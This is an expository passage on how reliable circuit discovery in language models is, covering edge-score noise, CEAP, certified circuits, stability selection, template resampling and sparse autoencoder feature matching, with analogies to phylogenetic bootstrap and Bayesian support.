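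Σ f(e)² / Σ f(e)

where both sums run over all edges. The reverse calculation is impossible, because many sets of support values give the same average. Researchers who have run the bootstrap already have the support values, so they can publish them alongside the index at no extra cost.

Méloux and colleagues sometimes found several peaks in the distribution of the index for GPT-2 small. They suggest the peaks could mean that the data fit several distinct circuits, or that a few edges near the cut-off kept entering and leaving the circuit. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to check which edges appear together.

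### Reducing the noise in edge scores

Edge scores vary from prompt to prompt even when they are exact. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact scores for two tasks in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's score was often about half its mean. With EAP's approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging removes much of this variation. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, and over 1,000 prompts about 3%. An edge that scores twice the cut-off then reliably stays above it, but edges within a few per cent of the cut-off can still change rank order.

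Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that some of the instability comes from how EAP-IG calculates scores. EAP-IG moves the input from the corrupted prompt to the clean one in K small steps. If a₀, a₁, …, a_K are an activation's values along the way and g₀, g₁, …, g_{K−1} are the slopes of the metric at the start of each step, its score is

(a_K − a₀) × (g₀ + g₁ + … + g_{K−1}) / K

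Their alternative, called conductance-based edge attribution patching or CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in the activation during that step:

g₀(a₁ − a₀) + g₁(a₂ − a₁) + … + g_{K−1}(a_K − a_{K−1})

Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, while the slope is 0 at the start of the first step and 2 at the start of the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × (0 + 2)/2 = 1. CEAP gives 0 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 0, which is more sensible because the metric was not responding to the activation while the activation was changing.

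Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP ranks edges correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches. If patching one branch changes the output more than patching another, CEAP gives the first branch the larger absolute score. EAP-IG can get this order wrong.

They compared CEAP with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B, using the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. For each sentence template, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000 and measured the overlap between the resulting circuits. CEAP's overlap was higher than EAP-IG's or about the same. Its circuits were also about as faithful, so any gain in stability did not come from choosing irrelevant edges.

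This is evidence that resampling variance comes partly from the scoring method and that better methods can reduce it. However, four samples are few, and samples from a single template vary less than samples from a dataset with several. The result does not show how stable CEAP would be on the mixed datasets researchers usually use.

### Dropping edges with unstable signs

Some edges help the model on one prompt and hurt it on another, so their scores change sign. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin and colleagues found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small had both positive and negative scores across ten samples of indirect-object data, as did 6.5% of edges in another model on multiple-choice questions. They used the bootstrap to remove such edges before building a circuit.

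For each edge, they calculated the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its average score over ten bootstrap datasets. They kept the edge only if the whole interval

μ ± 1.96 σ/√10

lay on one side of a threshold.

On the validation data, the filter raised the area under the faithfulness curve, which rewards overshooting the full model, in all six combinations of model and task. It worsened a second measure, the distance between the circuit's faithfulness and 1, in four of the six. An edge with an unstable sign may still be part of what the model does, so removing it can improve performance while making the circuit a less accurate description. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* suggests that filtering may help by suppressing strong but inconsistent components. The competition entry it discusses also used two other techniques, so the entry's scores do not isolate the filter's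 effect.

The interval is also too narrow. The standard deviation across bootstrap datasets already estimates the standard error, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about a third as wide as it should be. With a threshold of zero, the filter would keep an edge whose sign flipped in about a quarter of the replicates. More replicates would narrow the interval further, until almost every edge passed without any new evidence. A simpler filter would require the score to have the same sign in, say, 95% of replicates.

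### Certified Circuits

Anani and colleagues wanted a guarantee that small changes to a dataset would not change a circuit. Their method deletes each example independently with a fixed probability d, runs any discovery algorithm on what remains, and repeats this with 1,000 random deletion masks. It then makes one of three decisions about each component, using a cut-off τ:

- If the component's true inclusion frequency is above τ, the method certifies that it is in the circuit.
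- If the frequency is below 1 − τ, the method certifies that it is not in the circuit.
- Otherwise the method abstains and leaves the component out.

The 1,000 masks only estimate the true frequency, which is the one infinitely many masks would give. The method therefore runs a statistical test on them, corrected for the number of components, to give 99.9% confidence that all its decisions are correct.

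The guarantee covers up to r edits, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log d, rounded down

This is because a mask deletes all r edited examples with probability dʳ, and the edits then make no difference. The edits can therefore change an inclusion frequency by at most 1 − dʳ. For images, Anani and colleagues used τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6. One edit can lower a frequency of 0.95 to 0.55 at worst, but two could lower it to 0.31, so r is 1.

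The proof shows that a certified component stays in more than half of the runs after r edits. Anani and colleagues make the stronger claim that the decision stays the same. But a component could fall from 96% of runs to 56% after one edit, and a rerun with the same cut-off would then abstain.

In GPT-2 small, they certified circuits against as many as 59 edits. The datasets had only 100 prompts, and certifying against that many edits required deleting each prompt with probability 0.99. The average mask therefore left one prompt, and 37% of masks would leave none. Inclusion frequencies from such masks mostly reflect what the algorithm finds with one or two prompts, whereas a bootstrap replicate contains about 63 distinct prompts. An edge that only becomes clear after averaging over many prompts could therefore have very different inclusion frequencies under the two methods.

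On familiar kinds of prompt, the certified GPT-2 circuits were as accurate as ordinary EAP-IG circuits and had 38–75% fewer edges. For images, the certified circuits were more accurate than a majority vote over the same masks, which suggests that a strict cut-off can work better than majority rule. However, the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles. On one set of difficult images, certified circuits reached 94% accuracy and the full model only 7%, so the circuits were clearly not reproducing the full model's behaviour there.

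Anani and colleagues also ran the whole procedure with 40 random seeds on each of 100 image classes, and the circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.973. Only the masks changed between runs, so this shows that 1,000 masks are enough to make the frequencies precise, much as a biologist might check that 1,000 bootstrap replicates are enough. It doesn't show that new images would give the same circuit. In a more relevant test, on datasets with different kinds of images of the same classes, the certified circuits generally had higher overlap than the ordinary ones, though both varied widely on one of the datasets.

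### Stability selection

Stability selection, a related statistical method, limits how many irrelevant variables are selected, under certain assumptions. Neither bootstrap support nor certification limits how many irrelevant edges end up in a circuit. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (*Stability Selection*, 2008) proposed drawing many random samples of half the data, running a selection procedure on each, and keeping the variables selected in at least a share π of the samples. They chose half-size samples, drawn without replacement, because these behave most like bootstrap samples.

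They tried the method on 115 bacterial samples with activity levels for 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes to create variables they knew to be useless. A standard model-selection method chose 14 of the shuffled genes. When they plotted how often each gene was selected, at least four of the six unshuffled genes stood out clearly, and a version with extra randomisation separated all six from the shuffled genes.

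Suppose there are p variables and the procedure selects q of them on average. The expected number of false selections is then at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 10,000 edges, 100 selected from each sample and a cut-off of 0.9, the bound is 10,000/(0.8 × 10,000) = 1.25, so on average at most 1.25 irrelevant edges would pass the cut-off.

An irrelevant edge has at most a 1% chance of being selected from any one half-sample. If the data are split into two halves, its chance of being selected from both is at most 1% × 1%, or one in 10,000. An edge that appears in 90% of all half-samples must appear in both halves of at least 80% of such splits. Since an irrelevant edge appears in both halves of at most one split in 10,000 on average, its chance of reaching 80% is at most 0.0001/0.8, or 0.0125%. Among 10,000 irrelevant edges, the expected number that reach the 90% threshold is therefore at most 1.25.

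The bound grows quickly with circuit size. Selecting 300 edges from each sample instead of 100 raises it to 11.25. But choosing a small q to get a low bound can exclude real edges. *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014) recommends making q large enough for the procedure to select every relevant variable.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann also plotted each variable's selection frequency against the setting that controls how many variables the procedure selects. The same plot for circuits would show whether an edge's support depends on a particular choice of k.

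The error bound needs three assumptions that circuits may break:

- The examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- The procedure is no worse than random guessing at telling relevant variables from irrelevant ones.
- The irrelevant variables are exchangeable, which implies that the procedure is equally likely to select each of them.

The last assumption is the least plausible for circuits. Edges from components with large activations tend to get large scores, whatever the task. If 50 irrelevant edges scored highly for this reason in every sample, all 50 would pass the cut-off, even though the bound is 1.25. Many discovery algorithms also remove edges that do not connect to the rest of the circuit, so whether an edge is kept depends on its neighbours.

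Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, called exchangeability a very strong assumption and found a bound that does not need it. They draw half-samples in pairs, with no overlap between the two halves of a pair, and their result holds for any number of pairs. In the example, the bound is again 1.25, but the mistakes it limits are now edges that pass the cut-off despite having at most a 1% chance of selection from a random half-sample. The 50 edges with large activations would not count as mistakes, because the procedure selects them every time.

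Without exchangeability, then, the method controls how many rarely selected edges it includes, but not how many irrelevant ones. *Cluster Stability Selection* (2022) emphasises that how well stability selection works depends on how well it ranks the variables. It is also unclear what an irrelevant edge is in a neural network, since patching almost any edge may change the output slightly. A researcher would have to say how small an effect counts as irrelevant.

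Neither bound applies to the frequencies in CIRCUS, which come from varying the pruning thresholds instead of the prompts.

### Prompts from the same template

Stability selection and the bootstrap both treat prompts as independent, but many interpretability datasets use only a few sentence templates. Wu and colleagues used 14 templates for indirect objects, 30 for agreement and one for Greater-Than. Prompts generated from one template are independent samples only of what that template can produce. If the researcher wants to know how the model handles the task in general, the templates are part of the sample too.

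Suppose an edge's effect has a variance of 1 between templates and a variance of 1 between prompts with the same template. A researcher has 1,000 prompts, divided evenly among 14 templates. The variance of the average effect is 1/14 + 1/1,000, or about 0.072. If the prompts were independent, it would be 2/1,000, or 0.002. The 1,000 prompts therefore provide about as much information as 28 independent ones, and adding a million more from the same templates would not raise that number above 28.

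Felsenstein had the same worry about correlated characters, but interpretability researchers know which prompts share a template. They can therefore resample whole templates, drawing 14 from the 14 with replacement and including all the prompts from each template drawn.

Resampling prompts and resampling templates can give an edge very different support. An edge might have a large effect in one template and none in the other 13, but still score well enough on average to enter the circuit. If the researcher resamples prompts, every replicate will contain roughly 71 prompts from that template, so the edge may get close to 100% support. If the researcher resamples templates, 35% of replicates will not contain that template, so the edge can get at most 65% support.

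| Templates in which the edge matters | Highest possible support |
|---|---|
| 1 of 14 | 65% |
| 2 of 14 | 88% |
| 3 of 14 | 97% |

Felsenstein's rule of three reappears here, with templates instead of characters. An edge needs to matter in at least three templates to reach 95%.

Even templates may not be independent of each other. The 14 for indirect objects are seven sentences, each with the two names in either order, and the 30 for agreement are 15 constructions, each in a singular and a plural version. It would be safer to resample the seven sentences and the 15 constructions rather than the individual templates. Greater-Than has only one template, so no resampling scheme can show whether an edge would survive a change of wording, and the researcher has to write more templates to find out.

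Such differences are real. Wu and colleagues found two groups of agreement templates in GPT-2 small whose circuits had almost no overlap.

### What an edge's frequency can mean

Bootstrap support has three interpretations: repeatability, accuracy and the result of a test. Repeatability suits circuits best because researchers can check it by generating new prompts. They still need to be careful with support from a single dataset. Hillis and Bull found that support estimates repeatability imprecisely, and this probably applies to edges too. An edge close to the cut-off might get 60% support from one dataset and 95% from the next.

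The accuracy interpretation still requires a single true circuit. Stability selection has the same problem because its original bound requires a true set of relevant edges.

The test interpretation works better for edges than for clades in one respect, because the border between including and excluding an edge is a single number. That border has no curvature to correct and no equivalent of a point where three trees meet. Suppose a researcher keeps every edge with an average effect above 0.10, and one edge averages 0.13 over 100 independent prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.02, so the edge is 1.5 standard errors above the threshold and its bootstrap support is about 93.3%. One minus the support, 0.067, is approximately a P value for the hypothesis that the edge's true average effect is no more than 0.10.

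This P value concerns a threshold that the researcher chose, not whether the edge is part of a mechanism. It is also less exact if the researcher keeps the top 300 edges, because the threshold then changes with the scores of other edges. If the researcher tests all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a standard correction for multiple tests would require a P value below about 0.0000015. Observing a frequency that extreme would take more than 650,000 replicates, so it would be better to calculate the P value from the standard error.

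### Testing a fixed circuit

Researchers can also test a whole circuit after they have chosen it. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is disabled, the performance of the rest of the model should be unrelated to that of the full model.
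- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a randomly added path.

The minimality test gives a P value for each edge, and Shi and colleagues correct for the number of edges they test. They applied the tests to two circuits that researchers had built into models by hand and four they had discovered in trained models. The built-in circuits behaved as expected. Of the discovered ones, a circuit for repeating earlier text passed two of the three tests, and a circuit for completing code documentation passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the discovered circuits made little difference to how well they approximated the model.

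Passing these tests is weak evidence when there are few prompts, because each test assumes that the circuit is good unless there is enough evidence against it. In the equivalence test, Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit to outperform the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts. A circuit that outperformed the model on 14 out of 20 prompts would pass, since a true rate of 60% could easily produce that result, but one that did so on 140 out of 200 would fail.

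Shi and colleagues also developed tests that start from the opposite assumption. To pass the sufficiency test, a circuit has to be more faithful than a chosen share of random circuits of the same size. More data then makes it easier for a good circuit to pass, although random circuits are easy to beat.

A researcher can discover a circuit with one set of prompts and test it with another, which avoids the problem Felsenstein raised about choosing clades after seeing the tree. But this test does not measure whether a new sample of prompts would lead to the same circuit, and two circuits that share almost no edges could both pass.

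## What counts as finding the same part again

Bootstrap support is a count of matches, so it depends on the rule for deciding when two analyses have found the same thing. Felsenstein counted a clade as present in a replicate only if the replicate's tree had a clade with exactly the same species. Circuit researchers usually apply an equally strict rule to edges, which match only if they connect the same two components. Changing the rule can raise support from 0% to 99% with the same data and trees.

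### Rogue species

Biologists call a species rogue if its position changes from one replicate to the next, for example because its DNA sequence is incomplete. One rogue species can stop a replicate from matching a clade, just as one misplaced species can leave a strict consensus unresolved.

Large clades are the least likely to reappear intact. Suppose each member has an independent 1% chance of falling outside the clade in any replicate. A clade of 10 species then stays intact in 90% of replicates, one of 100 species in 37%, and one of 1,000 species in 0.004%, although the evidence about each species is equally good in all three cases.

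*Renewing Felsenstein's Phylogenetic Bootstrap in the Era of Big Data* (Lemoine, Domelevo Entfellner and colleagues, 2018) found this pattern in a tree of 9,147 HIV sequences. The clade for subtype B, a well-established group with 3,559 sequences in this tree, had only 3% support. In a random sample of about 570 sequences, most subtypes had at least 70% support.

The standard remedy is to remove the rogue species and repeat the analysis. Lemoine and colleagues tried this on two trees of 1,449 mammals, which they had built with different programs. A rogue-detection tool removed eight species from one tree and three from the other, but the number of clades with more than 70% support did not change. Hundreds of the remaining species were also somewhat unstable.

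### The transfer bootstrap

Lemoine and colleagues instead measure how close each replicate comes to containing a clade. A branch divides all the species in a tree into two groups. To compare it with a branch in a replicate, they count how many species would have to switch sides for the two divisions to be identical. They do this for every branch in the replicate and keep the smallest count, φ. If the smaller of the original branch's two groups has p species, then

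transfer support = 1 − (mean φ) / (p − 1)

The divisor is p − 1 because φ cannot exceed this value. Every replicate has a branch that separates one member of the smaller group from all other species, and moving the other p − 1 members across makes the two divisions match. In simulations with large random trees, φ was almost always close to this maximum, so transfer support was close to zero. *Distribution and asymptotic behavior of the phylogenetic transfer distance* proves that this holds for large trees of any shape.

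If a tree of several hundred species has a clade of 100, and exactly one member of that clade is misplaced in every replicate, the clade's ordinary bootstrap support is 0% because no replicate contains it exactly. But φ is 1 each time, so its transfer support is 1 − 1/99, or about 99%. The same mistake lowers transfer support more in a smaller clade, to 50% with three species and 0% with two.

The HIV subtype B clade had 99% transfer support, which means that about 36 of its 3,559 sequences would have to move in an average replicate. Lemoine and colleagues interpret this, like ordinary bootstrap support, as a measure of repeatability.

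One objection is that counting near matches can give high support to a wrong clade. The subtype B clade included two sequences that another program identified as mixtures of different subtypes, so it was not strictly correct. Lemoine and colleagues accept this, and they think the 3% support correctly reflected the clade's errors while the 99% correctly reflected how close it was to being right.

A near match is good enough for someone asking whether subtype B is a distinct lineage, but not for someone asking whether one particular species belongs to a clade of 100. Transfer support for that clade could be 99% even if the species fell outside it in every replicate.

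To answer such questions, biologists can count how often each species has to move. In one of the mammal trees, the clade of monkeys and apes also contained a rat and a jackal. The rat had to move in 659 of 1,000 replicates, which showed that it was misplaced. The count did not reveal the jackal's misplacement, because its position was very stable. The available part of its sequence closely resembled those of the monkeys and apes. Larger errors seem to be less of a problem, since transfer support in simulations was rarely high for branches that substantially contradicted the true tree.

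### Support for where a lineage came from

Genomic epidemiologists often care less about which genomes form a clade than about which virus a lineage evolved from. The measure that De Maio and colleagues developed for virus genomes, called SPRTA, gives an approximate probability for that origin. Consider a branch from an ancestor A to a descendant B. If T₁ is the original tree, T₂, T₃ and so on are trees in which B and everything below it attach elsewhere, and D is the data, then

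support = Pr(D | T₁) / (Pr(D | T₁) + Pr(D | T₂) + Pr(D | T₃) + …)

If the original tree makes the data four times as probable as one alternative does, and the other alternatives are negligible, support is 80%.

The genomes below B stay together in all of these trees, so the score is not evidence that they form a clade. It also assumes that the rest of the tree is right. A rogue genome below B should hardly affect the score.

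In one SARS-CoV-2 tree, a branch leading to over 163,000 genomes has only 7.6% support. The mutation on that branch reverses an earlier one, and the same reversal appears about 650 times within the parent lineage, so the mutation is weak evidence of where the branch belongs. One alternative origin for the branch had 5.0% support.

SPRTA scores can still be too high. In simulations, average support was typically 98–99% for mutations on the right branch, but 85–90% for mutations on the wrong one.

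Circuit researchers can't calculate SPRTA scores without a likelihood, but they can separate the same two questions. Suppose an attention head H appears in 60% of replicate circuits, and an edge from H to another head J appears in 57%. The edge is then present in 95% of the circuits that contain H, so most of the doubt about the edge comes from whether H belongs in the circuit, and very little from where H sends its output.

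### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Exact matching of edges may also miss similarities between whole circuits. Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt had five tokens (here, whole words), then a target token, ten distractors and the first five tokens again. The model had to produce the target next.

The researchers varied only how common the words were. They ranked words by frequency in the models' training data and made four bands of 703 words each, matched for length. A fifth condition mixed words from all the bands in proportion to their frequency. For each condition, they drew three sets of prompts and ran ACDC on five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), producing 75 circuits.

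The circuits appear specialised when compared edge by edge. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words had more edges. In all five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands. The table gives the mean Jaccard index within and between bands, the share of a circuit's edges that appeared in all five conditions, and the share of the circuit's accuracy that those shared edges recovered on their own.

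| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Edges in all five conditions | Accuracy they recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 74% | 71% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 51% | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 36% | 53% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 39% | 45% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 27% | 14% |

The differences between bands are statistically reliable but small. In the largest model, two circuits of equal size would share about 56% of their edges if they came from the same band and 54% if they came from different bands. Most of the variation between circuits would therefore have occurred with any new set of prompts, even one from the same band.

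The circuits also worked on words from other bands, with accuracy on average only two or three percentage points lower than on their own band. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

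Another of their tests is harder to interpret. They started with the edges common to all conditions and added those they describe as specific to one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 76 points on that band and 73 points on the others, a ratio of 97%. Across the five models, the ratio ranged from 81% to 97%.

But those gains equal the whole gap between the common edges and the complete circuits, while the paper also reports that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The added edges therefore probably included every edge in a band's circuit except the common ones. If so, the test shows that whole circuits transfer well, not that the edges unique to one band do. Either way, the results count against specialisation, because edges that add almost nothing can't have much of a specialised function.

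Transfer was weaker from common words to rare ones. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the common bands reached only 72% on the rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. When they repeated the study with 75 circuits for subject–verb agreement, the rare-word circuits were not consistently larger, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

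Majority-rule consensus did much better than strict consensus. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the common core and the complete circuits. The majority-rule circuits for subject–verb agreement also worked well.

The circuits are probably variations on one mechanism rather than independent routes to the answer. If the model had two independent routes, removing one would leave the other working, but removing any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to below 0.5%. The nearly disjoint circuits that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 may be a different phenomenon.

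### A task with two real mechanisms

To check that the tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, disabling attention heads in the later layers impaired only copying, while disabling MLPs in the same layers impaired only the memorised answers. The researchers therefore knew before running circuit discovery that these six models used different components for the two rules.

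| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Jaccard index | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Circuit accuracy | 99.9% | 58% |

The tests detected the difference in all six models. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other (the average transfer ratio was −6%). This shows that the method can distinguish two separate mechanisms in a small network built to contain them. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that it is weaker evidence that the method would detect two partly overlapping mechanisms in an ordinary language model.

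### Testing edges or testing components

Many studies use what Makou and colleagues call source-level evaluation, which is too coarse to show which edges matter. It restores every outgoing edge of any component with at least one outgoing edge in the circuit. If a circuit contains one of a head's 200 outgoing edges, the test also restores the other 199. Edge-level evaluation restores only the edges that the discovery method selected.

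In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions (the strict consensus) had an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and about 97% at source level. In the smallest model, the gap between the two levels was 22 points. A researcher who used only the source-level test would think the strict consensus was an almost complete circuit. But that test measures a set of components with all their outgoing connections, so it can't justify a claim about particular edges.

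The study also covers only one family of models, two simple tasks and one kind of variation in the prompts. ACDC makes a single decision about each edge for the whole prompt, so it would miss two bands using the same edge at different positions. The researchers did not look for differences inside components. The smallest advantage they could reliably detect for a circuit on its own band was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. In the copying task, they found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points. It disappeared when they set activations to zero instead of replacing them, but zeroing also reduced the three largest models almost to chance, which left little room for any difference to show.

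### Features from different training runs

Exact matching is impossible when the nodes of a circuit are learned features. Researchers often obtain these features by training a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. Feature 512 from one seed has no particular connection to feature 512 from another, so researchers need a rule for pairing features across seeds.

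Most rules use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The usual threshold is 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional activations would almost never be that close.

Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a strict criterion in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that writes it back into the activation. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders one to one, once with each kind of vector, and counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared in Pythia-160M and 30% in Llama 3 8B. Among nine Pythia autoencoders trained with different seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none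 of the other eight.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 with different seeds. For each feature in one autoencoder, they calculated the share of the other 95 that had a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. This share is effectively a support value, and it averaged about 75%. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of runs, and 10% recurred in at most 5%.

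The method of pairing features hardly matters. Gerasimov and colleagues got almost the same set of matched features whether they paired features one to one or matched each feature to its nearest counterpart. Paulo and Belrose also found little difference. The threshold for counting two features as a match matters more. Raising it reduced the share of stable features for every type of autoencoder tested.

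The number of seeds also matters if a feature has to recur in all of them, a weakness this rule shares with strict consensus. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders (2026)* calls a feature stable if it has a match in every other seed, and leaves features with only some matches unlabelled. A feature with a 75% chance of recurring in each run would be called stable 56% of the time with two other seeds, but only 32% of the time with four.

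Autoencoders with more stable features can also capture less of the variation in the activations. An older type had 81% stable features but captured only 83% of the variation, compared with 89% for the type with 52% stable features. Agreement also needs to be compared with the level expected by chance. In *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, autoencoders trained with limited compute reconstructed activations well enough to seem converged, but the similarity of their features was within 1.5% of that expected from random dictionaries.

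Features that do not recur individually may still occupy similar subspaces, just as two pairs of axes can describe the same plane even if no axis in one pair lines up with an axis in the other. Gerasimov and colleagues found this for unstable features from different seeds. However, the effective dimension of those subspaces was about 60% of the whole space's dimension, so a shared subspace is a much less specific match than a shared feature.

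### Matching features by what they do

Two features can point in the same direction but respond to different inputs, so Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compared their effects. Li paired features from different seeds in two image models, removed each feature in turn and recorded the change in the model's output. A pair passed if the two changes differed by at most half the size of the first. Each row of the table covers 2,560 pairs.

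| Model and layer | Similarity above 0.7 | Same effect |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 512 (20%) | 304 (12%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 1,338 (52%) | 1,057 (41%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, smaller dictionary | 2,016 (79%) | 1,790 (70%) |

Every pair that passed also had similar vectors, but in the first row, 208 of the 512 pairs with similar vectors failed. When Li shuffled the pairings, none passed, so chance does not explain the matches.

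Li also tried to reproduce each feature's effect with a weighted combination of all the features from the other seed. In the first row, this raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345. So even when features from two seeds share a subspace, as Gerasimov and colleagues' did, those from one seed may not be able to reproduce the effect of a particular feature from the other, though the two studies used different models.

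The functional rule was stricter than the structural one for Li's features, but Makou and colleagues found circuits that were quite different in structure and yet almost interchangeable. This is partly because Li required nearly the same change in the model's whole output, while the circuits only had to get the right answer about as often.

### Same edges, similar edges, same function

Researchers can compute support for a circuit with any of three kinds of match, but each supports a different claim.

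| What counts as a match | What high support justifies saying | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Same edges | The method will probably select this connection again with new prompts of the same kind | Whether another connection could do the same job |
| Similar edges | The method will probably select some connection from this group again | Which connection it will be, and whether they are interchangeable |
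| Same function | The circuits can replace each other on the tested prompts, by the chosen metric | Which edges are responsible, and whether the circuits compute the answer in the same way |

The researcher has to define when two edges count as similar. One option is to group components by role. If a main head and its backup each appear in half of the replicates and never together, each has 50% support, but a group containing both has 100%. The researcher has to choose the groups before seeing the results, because merging heads until support looks high would prove nothing. A group that included every head in a layer would get 100% support for almost any task, so the researcher should also report the support of random groups of the same size.

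Copying the transfer bootstrap directly would be less useful. Its nearest equivalent for circuits is the average share of a circuit's edges that each replicate contains, which equals the average support of those edges. A 100-edge circuit missing one edge in every replicate would score 99%, even if that edge were its only connection to the output.

A researcher could measure functional support as the share of replicate circuits that reach, say, 95% of the original circuit's accuracy on new prompts, using edge-level evaluation. Functional support can be high when edge support is low. Makou and colleagues found that in Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges for a frequency band appeared in all three of its circuits, yet the circuits worked about as well on each other's prompts as on their own. These results give some confidence that the circuits were interchangeable for copying, but they don't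 give the same confidence in most of the individual edges.

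## Bayesian clade posteriors and what a posterior over circuits would need

Consensus frequencies, bootstrap support and transfer support measure how often an analysis gives the same result, not the probability that a clade is real. Bayesian inference produces that probability, called the clade posterior, but its reliability depends on the model of evolution and the prior.

### From trees to clades

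The posterior probability of a tree T, given the data D, is

P(T | D) = P(D | T) P(T) / Σ P(D | T′) P(T′)

where P(T) is the tree's prior and the sum runs over all possible trees T′. The likelihood P(D | T) is an average over all the branch lengths and mutation rates that the prior allows. To get a clade's posterior, biologists add up the posteriors of all the trees that contain it. If a clade occurs in three trees with posteriors of 50%, 30% and 12%, and otherwise only in trees of negligible probability, its posterior is 92%.

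Biologists usually cannot calculate the sum in the denominator, because there are too many possible trees. They estimate the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a method that moves at random from tree to tree and visits each one in proportion to its posterior. In the simplest version, the program repeats three steps:

1. Propose a small change to the current tree, such as moving a branch or altering its length.
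2. Multiply likelihood by prior for both the new tree and the old one, and divide the new value by the old.
3. Accept the change if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio.

The denominator is the same for both trees and cancels, so the program never has to compute it. The biologist discards the early part of the run, which still depends on the starting tree, and counts how many of the remaining trees contain each clade.

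*RNA-based Phylogenetic Methods*, by Hudelot, Gowri-Shankar and colleagues, applied this method to RNA genes from 69 mammals. They ran the program four times from random starting points, discarded the first 1.4 million cycles of each run, and saved a total of 160,000 trees. Three of the four main groups of placental mammals had a posterior of 100%, and the fourth had 96%. The order of the earliest splits was much less certain. Afrotheria (elephants and their relatives) and Xenarthra (sloths, anteaters and armadillos) formed a clade in 52% of the trees, Xenarthra branched off first in 31%, and Afrotheria branched off first in 17%. The four runs gave similar numbers, which is evidence that the sampling worked, but extra runs, like extra bootstrap replicates, add no evidence about mammals.

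### Why posteriors usually exceed bootstrap support

A bootstrap analysis varies the data, while a Bayesian analysis keeps the data fixed and compares trees. Their support values differ most when a clade has little but reliable evidence. Suppose two species share a new letter at a single site, and the model gives any further change a probability of about 1%. The tree that groups the two species requires one change and its two rivals each require two, so the data are about 100 times as probable under the first tree as under either rival. With equal priors, the clade's posterior is 100/102, or 98%, but its bootstrap support is only 63%.

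Mar, Harlow and Ragan (2005), in *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data*, compared the two measures on 21 sets of real protein sequences. Posteriors reached 100% when bootstrap support was only about 80%. For clades that both methods found and that had less than 85% bootstrap support, the best-fitting line was

posterior = 36 + 0.77 × bootstrap support

with both in per cent. Bootstrap support of 60% therefore corresponded to a posterior of about 82%, though the line explained only about 42% of the variation. Nobody knows the true trees for these proteins, so the comparison cannot show which measure is closer to the truth.

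Mistakes in the model affect the posterior. In the paired regions of an RNA molecule, a change on one side usually goes with a change on the other. Hudelot and colleagues point out that treating the paired sites as independent effectively counts the same evidence twice. This squares the odds, so a clade with odds of 9 to 1 (90%) would get odds of 81 to 1 (99%).

### When posteriors are calibrated

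Suppose a biologist draws a tree and its branch lengths at random from the prior, simulates DNA on that tree, and analyses the DNA with the same prior and model. Over many repeats, clades with a posterior of 80% will be real 80% of the time. This follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it holds even for clades that the biologist picks after seeing the inferred tree. A P value based on bootstrap support lacks this advantage.

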